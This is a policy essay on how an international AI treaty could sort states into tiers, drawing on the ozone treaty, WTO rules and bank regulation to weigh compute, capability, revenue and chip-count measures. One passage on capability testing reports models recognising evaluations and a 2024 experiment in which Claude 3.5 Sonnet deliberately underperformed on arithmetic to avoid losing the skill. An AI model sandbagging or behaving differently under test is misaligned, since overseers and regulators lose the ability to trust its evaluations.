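When the US Senate approved the protocol's latest amendment in September 2022, it also adopted a proposal that would oblige the secretary of state to seek the removal of China's developing-country status, as Lee explained in *The Kigali Amendment Places America at a Competitive Disadvantage*. The United States put the question on the agenda of the parties' meeting in October 2023. It was the first time one party had nominated another for a change of status, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023). China called the proposal an attempt to politicise the treaty. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that only a state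 itself could request such a change. Delegates left the item in brackets, meaning they had not agreed to discuss it.

Turkey, Georgia and Moldova changed category because of how other organisations classed them, and the states that moved up did so at their own request. The record does not support what Bahrain's delegate told the meeting, that the parties had always based these decisions on consumption.

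American allies disliked the proposal too. In emails published by ToxicDocs (2023), an online archive, German officials expected it to fail and feared it would offend China. Finnish officials thought the classification would soon be outdated but wanted to review the criteria instead of "picking" one country as a target. They pointed to the OECD's list of aid recipients, which countries leave after three years with income per head above a threshold. Even with a published threshold, Finnish and French officials disagreed about whether China had exceeded it. The Finns believed it had already done so for one year, while the French put China about $1,000 below it.

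CEI's *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties* reports that China's status had not changed by the end of the parties' 2024 meeting. CEI, an American free-market group, wants Congress to withhold money until the status changes.

### The Kigali groups

The amendment that the Senate approved dates from October 2016, when the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older refrigerants. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties used no new numerical test to sort states. They kept the existing division into developed and developing countries, and split each side by naming exceptions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*:

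| Group | Baseline: average HFC consumption in | plus this share of the HCFC baseline | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 15% | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries (Group 1) | 2020–22 | 65% | freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
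| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates (Group 2) | 2024–26 | 65% | freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

HCFCs are an intermediate generation of refrigerants that countries are also phasing out. The baselines include part of past HCFC use because many HCFC users were expected to switch to HFCs.

Developing countries needed more than one group because their governments wanted freeze dates up to ten years apart. According to a table from the Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy organisation, Latin American and Pacific island states proposed a freeze in 2021, China in 2025 or 2026, the Gulf states in 2028, Iran in 2029 and India in 2031. A single early date might have lost India's support, but a late one would have let China, the largest producer, increase production for years longer.

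The countries in Group 2, the late group, had a practical case for later dates because they are hot and many of their people were only beginning to buy air conditioners. India's demand for cooling will more than double by 2035 under current policies, according to a projection in The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). But bargaining also shaped the group. The Gulf states got the baseline and freeze date they had proposed, although several are very rich. Pakistan had proposed the same dates as China but ended up with later ones.

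Group 2's final cut is a larger percentage than Group 1's, but the later baseline offsets this. Suppose a country consumes 100 units of HFCs in 2021, its consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and the HCFC share adds 26 units. In Group 1, its baseline is about 126, and an 80 percent cut leaves 25. In Group 2, which has more time to make its cuts, its baseline is about 173, and an 85 percent cut leaves 26.

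Easier terms have not persuaded every reluctant state to ratify. In November 2026, 22 of the protocol's 198 parties had yet to ratify the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Five of them, Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, are among the 15 states that the decision named for special terms. A third of the named states had therefore not ratified, compared with 9 percent of the other parties. The terms may still have helped, since the states that got them were probably already the least willing to ratify.

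The parties added one new numerical test to the package, for exempting some equipment in very hot countries. The exemption requires a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C for at least two months a year over ten years. This test is much safer than one based on reported consumption because a government cannot change its country's temperatures to move into a different tier.

### What the number should measure

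The drafters of an AI test must choose whether to measure a stock or a flow. The ozone test measured a flow, the amount consumed in a year, and ignored the CFCs already inside old refrigerators. A flow test for AI could count the chips a country bought each year, but a country that bought 300,000 chips in 2027 and none in 2028 would then drop out of the heavier tier while all 300,000 were still running. Counting installed chips avoids this problem, but someone must track which chips have broken or left the country.

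Flows also depend heavily on the years chosen. Any baseline that sets future limits gives governments a reason to consume more during the years it covers. Chance events can also distort a baseline, and at the 2023 meeting Cuba and others asked for help for countries where the pandemic had done so.

Drafters must also choose between **reported and independently measured** figures. The two can differ widely, as they have for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. In 2023 the protocol's technical panel told the parties that atmospheric measurements did not match what governments reported, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) found the discrepancy still under discussion. Air samples can show that someone is under-reporting, but not easily who. Computing leaves no comparable trace in the air, so an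 AI test would have to rely on sales records and inspections.

Finally, the threshold can be **fixed or indexed**. The 0.3-kilogram threshold never changed, which did little harm while consumption was falling, but AI computing capacity is growing fast. A country with 20,000 chips that doubled its stock every year would cross a fixed threshold of 100,000 in less than three years, even if its share of the world total stayed the same. Eventually most countries might be in the top tier. An indexed threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's chips, would keep the tier small. But a country could then double its capacity and still move down a tier because others had tripled theirs, even though its own chips were no safer than before.

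### Chips per head and chips in total

The choice between a per-head and an absolute measure can reverse the result. Take two invented states and count their chips in H100-equivalents, each equal in computing capacity to one Nvidia H100:

| | Population | H100-equivalents | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, rich host state | 2 million | 200,000 | 100 |
| Large, populous state | 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 1 |

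Only the small state is in the heavier tier if that tier begins at 10 chips per 1,000 people, and only the populous state is in it if it begins at 500,000 chips in total.

For dangerous training runs the absolute measure is clearly better, because training a model takes the same number of operations whatever the state's population. But the threshold of 500,000 chips is too high. At 40 percent of peak speed, the small state's 200,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about two weeks. An absolute threshold of 100,000 chips would put both states in the heavier tier.

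A per-head measure suits questions of fairness. If the parties were allocating permits to install more chips, the populous state could reasonably object that it had only a hundredth as many chips per head. A single treaty could use total chips to decide which states must admit inspectors and chips per head to decide which may install more.

### Lists compared with tests

Lists give states more certainty about their tier than numerical tests do. Under the ozone treaty's test, Malta paid contributions for 1991 and 1992, then learned in 1993 that it had belonged to the tier with lighter obligations since 1991. But with a test, a government knows what would change its tier, which Turkey could not learn from Annex I of the climate convention.

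In principle, tests also adapt better than lists. The ozone test reclassified Bahrain and Malta within three years, while the climate lists barely changed in thirty. But the ozone test only moved states towards lighter duties, and it stopped admitting new states in 1999. To move states towards heavier duties as well, a test has to stay open, measure something that the treaty is not abolishing, and apply to states that would rather not be reclassified.

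Numerical tests are more open to manipulation than lists after the treaty begins. Governments can adjust their data, time their purchases or, in the case of AI, keep chips in a neighbouring country. They can manipulate lists mainly during negotiations, while negotiators are deciding where to place each state.

**Negotiation** is the hardest to judge. With a list, states can strike separate bargains, as they did at Kigali. A test avoids labels, and the uproar over China in 2023 shows how much labels matter. However, every delegation will calculate where each proposed number would put it and its rivals, so negotiating a test can become negotiating an unwritten list.

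Adaptability probably matters most for AI, because the ranking of states below the United States and China can change within two or three years. That favours a numerical test, provided the parties can verify the count.

They could also use a test to propose a change and a vote to confirm it. The Montreal parties did this with Malta and Bahrain, approving the change at a meeting after the figures showed that both qualified. No government then has to accuse another, and the parties can catch errors in the data. The weakness is that a state can block its own promotion if the vote requires consensus, and German officials noted in the 2023 emails that the parties had always decided that way.

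Reversing the default would fix most of this. A technical body could publish the count each year, and a state above the threshold would move up unless, say, two thirds of the other parties voted to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already handles challenge inspections this way. The United States and China might still refuse to join on those terms, so the drafters could name both in the top tier from the start and use the test for everyone else.

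## Compute, model capability and developer size as measures

The ozone treaty could count kilograms of known chemicals, but there is no unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Legislators have instead based their tests on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much money its developer earns. They wrote these tests for companies and their products, so a treaty would also have to turn the results into a measure of a state.

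### The European threshold and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets two levels of obligation for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally put a model on the lower level if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the higher level, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

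Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines explain that such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU is therefore testing for capability and using compute as a convenient proxy.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the provider may argue in the same notification that the model is an exception. It could submit test results that put the model well behind the leaders. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The duties continue while the Commission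 decides.

The Commission can also extend the heavier duties to a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The panel was still getting established in late 2026. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

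These corrections make a crude measure much more tolerable, but they require an authority that can overrule a company. The EU has one because its members gave the Commission that power. The United States and China would have to create a body that could rule that a model from either country was more dangerous than its FLOP count suggested, and the drafts discussed earlier show that both would strongly want a veto over it.

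California's threshold is ten times higher and has no such corrections. The law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition does not consider capability, so it includes a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations that performs badly and excludes one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ that can help design a weapon. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition, but the legislature has to make any change.

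### What counts as training

Both laws count computation beyond the first large training run. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to write all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible.

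Providers need not count compute used for failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts in reinforcement learning. Nor need they count the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent and 5 × 10²⁴ to distill it, the smaller model stays below the presumption threshold, although it owes much of its ability to a run that used ten times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but only if it became aware of it.

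Modifying another company's model creates a different gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifying company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifying company could therefore use up to 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties, even though that much compute would be enough to trigger the presumption for a new model.

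The developer can check the total most easily, since it has the logs. Outsiders can multiply parameters by tokens if the developer publishes both, which the leading companies mostly don't. The other method needs only the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

An inspector can use this formula to calculate an upper limit on compute even without cooperation. Ten thousand H100s running at full peak speed for 90 days could perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so they cannot have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

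Providers' own figures are less precise. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold. The Commission can demand documents, and it sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. California's annual review must consider whether people outside the company could verify a definition, which would also be useful for treaty drafters to consider.

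### A Swiss example

Apertus is a language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, presents it as a public good that other countries can build on, because its parameters, training data and methods are all open. That openness also makes it easy to check. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

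6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Threshold | Where it applies | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, general-purpose model | 63 times above |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibition in several draft treaties | 6.3 times above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, systemic risk | at 63 percent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, frontier model | at 6.3 percent |

Adding the EU's 30 percent error margin gives 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is still below the systemic-risk threshold. The developers would have crossed the threshold if they had trained the same model on about 24 trillion tokens. They would then have lost the EU's exemption from some documentation duties, which applies only to open models without systemic risk.

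Apertus is a lightly regulated public good under European law and falls outside the scope of Californian law, but several draft treaties would have forbidden a university to train it. Although nobody thinks it is among the world's most dangerous models, the drafters chose limits that would cover it to allow for later gains in efficiency.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better data, model designs and training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. If the saving is a factor of *g* a year, then

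compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. That is far below the Californian threshold and only just above the European one. A year later it will require 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than was used to train Apertus.

Estimates of *g* vary a lot. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving every 5 to 14 months, with a best guess of about 8 months. That means an annual factor between 1.8 and 5.3, with a best guess of 2.8. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that it was about 4. Later that year, a group at MIT found that much of the historical gain appears only in very large models, so progress for small ones may have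 been much slower.

After two years, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the low end of the range and 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the high end. The EU's threshold would still catch it in the first case, with room to spare, but miss it in the second. How well a fixed threshold in a treaty worked would therefore depend on which estimate is right.

More and more developers can afford to train models that exceed any fixed compute threshold. In early 2025 the European Commission said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, and that training one cost tens of millions. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing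 so. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold in the coming years, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

These two trends call for opposite corrections. If the purpose is to regulate the most advanced models of the day, as it is in the EU, the number should rise, because a 10²⁵ model is no longer near the front. If the purpose is to control a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, the number should fall, because the danger gets cheaper to build. A treaty that leaves its purpose vague will give its reviewers no way to decide even the direction of a change. (How to index a threshold or schedule its review is a question for the rules on moving between tiers.)

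Researchers also disagree about how often to revisit the threshold. The Miotti draft has its parties review it at least once a year, while other researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite think it may need revising every couple of months, though treaty bodies rarely act that often.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

The formula of six operations per parameter per token fits ordinary training, which uses existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Learning from a token takes about six more, so the total is about eight for text the developer uses and two for text it discards. A threshold that counts all these operations still works in principle, but outsiders can no longer calculate the total from just the published parameter count and number of training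 tokens.

The harder problem is that a little reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability. DeepSeek reported that turning DeepSeek-V3 into its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, that is roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6 percent of the compute used to train V3. Yet R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming. A law based only on total compute would have made little distinction between the two models.

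A training compute threshold does not count the computation used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, or if many copies try and a program picks the best answer. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computation to answer, with the same training compute.

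This weakens the case for training compute as the only measure. But a company that wants to run thousands of copies of a model for hours on each task still needs many chips, and chips are fairly easy to count. Stauffacher warns that capable models are also moving onto small devices outside large data centres, where nobody could monitor them in the same way. That is a bigger worry for older capabilities than for the most advanced ones, which usually need a lot of hardware at first.

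### Testing what a model can do

Since compute matters mainly as a sign of capability, regulators could instead measure capability directly. Distillation, better algorithms and longer thinking would not distort such a measure. A study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's research service, proposes a way of doing this for the AI Act. It would give models several standard tests, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems), and combine the results into one score, using a statistical method to find the weights that best capture the differences between models. The authorities would pick a reference model, and any model that scored higher would count as having high-impact capabilities.

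Capability tests become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. When researchers published GPQA in late 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39 percent of its questions correctly, and specialists in the relevant fields about 65 percent. By February 2026 Google reported 94 percent on the Diamond set for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the remaining questions are probably faulty, so a much better model could hardly score higher. Once the reference model is near the maximum score, the test can't distinguish a frontier model from one that is a year behind. The study recommends updating the method every six months, but a treaty body would have to get governments to agree on each new test when they knew how their own models scored on it.

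Results also depend on how the tester runs the test. Rewording a question can change a model's score, as can giving the model tools, more time or better surrounding software. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that changing only the computing resources available during Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, moved a model's score by six percentage points, which is often more than the gap between leading models. If a tier began at 70 percent, a government could easily find a defensible set-up in which its own company's model scored 67.

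A treaty could prescribe one test set-up for everybody, which would make the comparison fair but understate what a model could do for a determined user with better software. Testing each model with the best tools available is safer, but then the testers' skill affects the result, and a state with weak testers would get low scores for its models.

The most awkward difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert assessment that many governments support, found that models had become more likely to distinguish between testing and real use. In an account of its Claude Opus 4.6 model published the same month, Anthropic said that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had tried an early version but gave no formal assessment. The model so often remarked that it was probably in a test that Apollo did not think it could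 learn much about its behaviour without considerably more work.

Apollo was testing the model's behavior, not its capabilities. But a model that detects it is being tested might also hide an ability. In an experiment Apollo published in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a document saying that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it did too well on a test. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The scenario was artificial, and nobody has shown that a model has deceived a regulator in this way. The developer also has a motive to hide a model's abilities, and could train the model to do badly on the tests that decide its tier.

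This undermines one of the better arguments for capability tests. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon, but one that answers them badly is probably safe in that respect. The inference from a bad score to safety holds only if the model performed as well as it could. If it may not have, a low score is weak grounds for putting anyone in the lighter tier. The British government's AI safety institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

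Anyone can test a model that is on sale. To test unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous, testers need the developer's cooperation or a legal power like the Commission's. Such testing is very sensitive between rival countries. An American company that let Chinese inspectors find out exactly how well its model could attack computer networks would be giving away military information.

Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage than as the initial rule applied to everyone. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend keeping the most rigorous and costly safety tests for models that have already passed a capability threshold or that will be used in high-risk fields. Compute could be used for the first sorting because the figure is available before training starts, whereas a finished model can only be tested afterwards.

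### How large the developer is

California also applies a size test. A frontier model developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figure. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold.

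| Duty in California | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | also summarise risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | none | publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Use inside the company | none | send the state a summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months |
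| Serious incidents | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | the same |
| Honesty | no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | nor about compliance with the safety plan |

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, puts large developers under a new office in the state's financial regulator. It also gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

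Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, and it is fairly easy to check because companies keep accounts that auditors sign and tax authorities read. California's legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then have to legislate again.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that raised several billion dollars from investors, spent it on a frontier model and sold nothing would have to report incidents in California but would not need a safety plan. California's revenue threshold also uses the previous year's figure, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 stays below it throughout 2027, even if it earns $1 billion that year.

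Revenue is an even worse measure internationally, because a military laboratory or state research institute may have none. A treaty that used California's revenue threshold would impose its strictest duties on listed American companies and could exempt a government project with the same model. If a treaty considers developer size at all, it should probably do so only to decide how much paperwork a developer must do, and apply the prohibitions and incident-reporting duties to everyone.

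Another measure of size is the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring how widely people use a model, since some harms, such as bias, matter more as use spreads. The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider this when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Reach is a sensible measure for everyday harms, but it may understate the risk of a catastrophe, since a model that a company uses only internally could cause one despite having almost no reach.

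### The example of systemic banks

Bank regulators have worked on a similar problem for longer. After the 2008 crisis, they wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee, where the main countries' regulators meet, sorts these banks by a score instead of one threshold. The score averages a bank's share of the total for all large banks in five categories: size, links to other financial firms, difficulty of replacement, complexity, and cross-border activity.

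Suppose a bank accounts for 3 percent of the total size, 2 percent of the links, 4 percent of the services that are hard to replace, 1 percent of the complexity and 2 percent of the cross-border activity. Its score is the average, 2.4 percent. The score determines how much additional capital the bank needs, as a share of its assets weighted by risk. This capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses:

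| Score | Additional capital |
|---|---|
| below 1.3% | none |
| 1.3% to 2.3% | 1% |
| 2.3% to 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 3.3% to 4.3% | 2% |
| 4.3% to 5.3% | 2.5% |
| above 5.3% | 3.5% |

This bank needs an extra 1.5 percent. The regulators recalculate the scores every year and publish a list, which had 29 banks in November 2025. Supervisors may also move a bank when its score is misleading, but the Committee intends them to do so only in exceptional cases and to give reasons.

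Stauffacher treats this as an example for AI regulation to follow, because the regulators combined numbers with judgement and left ordinary banking to each country. He proposes binding rules for models that use 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Requiring both looks too narrow. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, so the rules could not apply to the decision to train it. A second company that matched the leader would also escape the rules, because its model would no longer be beyond the state of the art.

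The rising steps are more useful to copy. A developer just above a single threshold has a lot to gain by dropping below it, whereas a bank that moves down one step usually lowers its capital requirement by only half a percentage point. Using several indicators also makes manipulation harder, though not impossible. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2021 that some banks shrank the relevant activities towards the end of the year, when regulators took the measurements, and the Basel Committee has since proposed using averages over the year. Counting a developer's AI chips only on 31 December would create the same incentive.

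Shares are harder to transfer to AI because they have the same weakness as an indexed chip threshold. If every developer's models became able to design a new virus, each developer would keep its old score. An AI index would need at least one fixed danger threshold alongside the relative ones.

The Basel standards are not a treaty. National regulators agree on them and then write them into their own law, with variations. Regulators can revise a formula after a consultation, which is much quicker than amending a treaty, but no court can make a country comply.

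### From a company to a state

So far these measures describe a model or a company. To put a state in a tier, the drafters must decide which models and companies belong to it and how to combine them. They could take the largest training run, the total of installed chips, or the most capable model. Three invented states show how far apart the answers can be:

| | Largest run on its territory | Largest run by its own companies | Installed chips (H100-equivalents) | Best model by its own companies |
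|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 3 × 10²⁶ | none | 400,000 | none |
| Home | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶, all of it in Host | 20,000 | at the frontier |
| Crowd | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵, by each of ten companies | 600,000 | a year behind |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Host is in the heavier tier if training runs are counted by where they happen, and Home is in it if they are counted by the developer's nationality. Crowd is outside it either way, although its companies together do more training than anyone else. With a threshold of 100,000 chips, Host and Crowd are in the heavier tier and Home is not. If the test is the most capable model, only Home is in it. The split between Host and Home is plausible. In the same interview, which Taiwan's Central News Agency conducted and UDN published, Martens said that some of Europe's best start-ups keep their headquarters in Europe but train in the United States.

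**The largest training run** is the measure closest to the activity that causes concern, but a state moves up a tier only after someone has completed or declared a large run. A developer can also divide a run between two countries to keep each part small, and a secret run doesn't count until someone discovers it.

**Installed chips** indicate what a state could train next. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month, whatever it has done before. Counting chips also covers the compute used to run models, which training thresholds miss. However, it will place heavier obligations on some states whose chips only run chatbots or recommend films, and it puts a state like Home in a light tier even though its company may know how to build the world's most dangerous model.

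**The most capable model** is the hardest measure to attribute to a state. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, people in every country can run it within hours, so in one sense all states then have the same capability. The measure makes sense only if it refers to the best model that a state's own companies have developed. Even then, it has every weakness of the capability tests, and governments rather than companies would dispute the scores.

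Chips are the best of these measures for sorting states into tiers, because inspectors can count them, the counts can be added up across companies, and the result doesn't depend on a test in which a model might deliberately underperform. A state like Home need not escape obligations under this system, because the treaty could also require every party, whatever its tier, to answer for large training runs by its own companies wherever they take place.

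## Rules for moving states between tiers

A treaty that sorts states by installed chips needs a procedure for changes in the count, which can happen quickly. In 2024 the American company xAI said it had installed 100,000 H100s in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. A state with a suitable building and enough electricity could therefore go from almost no chips to the example threshold of 100,000 given above in about four months. It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a month later.

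A state graduates when it moves from one tier to another as its circumstances change. The word comes from development policy, where it means leaving a group of poorer countries that get easier terms. Most existing graduation rules take years to move a country.

### The parts of a graduation rule

Suppose a treaty's heavier tier begins at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a state passes that number. In this example, the trigger that starts the procedure is a count above the threshold. A confirmation period then guards against errors and brief peaks, for instance by requiring two high counts in a row. Next, the state itself, a secretariat that only does the arithmetic, or the parties by vote could decide that the state has moved. Notice is the time between that decision and the first new duty. During a phase-in, the duties take effect in stages, perhaps with reports in the first quarter and inspectors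 in the second. Finally, the rule needs a procedure for returning a state to the lighter tier if its count falls.

Each part is easy to defend by itself, but the delays add up:

total delay = wait for the next count + confirmation + decision + notice + phase-in

### Choosing one's own status

The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members follow common trade rules, has the simplest procedure, because members classify themselves. A member that declares itself a developing country can claim "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines or exceptions. WTO agreements don't define a developing country or say how a member stops being one. The only fixed class is the least developed countries, which the WTO takes from a UN list. The United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) counts 157 provisions for special treatment and cites a British estimate that more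 than three quarters of members can use them.

The United States tried to replace self-declaration with a rule in 2019. Under its draft decision, the United States' *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019), a member would lose special treatment in current and future negotiations if any one of these was true:

- it belonged to the OECD or had begun to join;
- it belonged to the G20;
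- the World Bank had classed it as high-income for three consecutive years;
- it had accounted for at least 0.5 percent of world trade in goods for three consecutive years.

India has a low average income but would have lost special treatment because it is in the G20, and Vietnam would have lost it because of its large exports. Membership of a group is easy to check but can have little to do with a country's needs, and a state could avoid the OECD test by not applying to join. The draft also seems to give states no way to regain special treatment, so a state that met the trade test for three years would remain excluded even if its exports later collapsed.

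In *General Council Meeting* (2019), a statement to the other WTO members, India called the criteria arbitrary and said special treatment was a right it had already made concessions to obtain. The WTO decides by consensus, so objections from India and others were enough to stop the draft.

The American campaign did better outside the formal process. Between March 2019 and March 2020, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica each promised not to use special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, although all four kept the developing-country label. Brazil made its promise in a joint statement in which President Trump supported its bid to join the OECD. Trump had also threatened to stop treating some self-declared developing countries as such unless there was progress at the WTO within 90 days. South Korea announced its promise in October 2019, just after that period ended.

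China made a similar promise in September 2025, when it said it would not seek new special treatment at the WTO. A Chinese delegate presented the decision as a sign of commitment from a major developing country, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO*. But Kanth, who covers the WTO for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that China kept its developing-country status and the special terms it got when it joined. According to Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, China can no longer demand lighter obligations in new agreements. Negotiators told Kanth that few negotiations were under way, so the immediate effect was small. The United States objects that the pledge is conditional and leaves out certain provisions.

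The WTO still has no general graduation rule. At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States and the European Union pressed for limits on access to special treatment (Goh, *Push to Dismantle Development at the WTO*, 2026). The draft declaration on reform put off substantive recommendations until the next conference (Down To Earth, *WTO MC14*), which is due in 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) suggests that members are mostly keeping the discussion going until the politics changes.

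### Exits by arithmetic

The WTO subsidies agreement does move members between tiers without asking them. It generally prohibits export subsidies, which are payments that depend on a company exporting its goods. Part (b) of its Annex VII exempts each country on a list of poor countries until its income per head reaches $1,000. Ministers clarified in the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001) that this means $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three consecutive years, and that a country returns to the list if its income falls back below that level.

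The WTO's staff, the Secretariat, does the calculation. These are some of its figures in the WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013):

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | $1,052 | $1,100 | $1,126 | off the list |
| Indonesia | $944 | $1,097 | $1,125 | stays, with two years above |
| Guyana | $1,003 | $1,013 | $928 | stays, after falling back |
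| India | $871 | $926 | $966 | stays |

Guyana shows the value of a confirmation period, since a rule that required only one qualifying year would have removed it just before its income fell. The adjustment for inflation mattered even more. In 2011, 19 of the 21 countries were above $1,000 in current dollars, but only five had left the list.

India later crossed the line, and the agreement was unclear about what should happen next. The Secretariat's figures put India above $1,000 for 2013 to 2015, and in 2018 the United States challenged its export subsidies. India argued that it now had eight years to phase them out. The agreement does give other developing countries eight years, but counted from 1 January 1995, when the WTO Agreement entered into force. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that this period had ended long before India graduated. India appealed to a tribunal that soon lost its quorum,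 and the two governments dropped the case in 2023. A treaty can avoid this problem by starting each state's phase-in on the day it graduates.

Another rule in the same agreement applies product by product. A developing country becomes "export competitive" in a product when its exports make up at least 3.25 percent of world trade in that product for two consecutive years. It must then phase out its export subsidies for that product over two years, or eight if it is on the Annex VII list. A country that becomes export competitive in textiles can therefore keep its subsidies for shoes while it phases out those for textiles.

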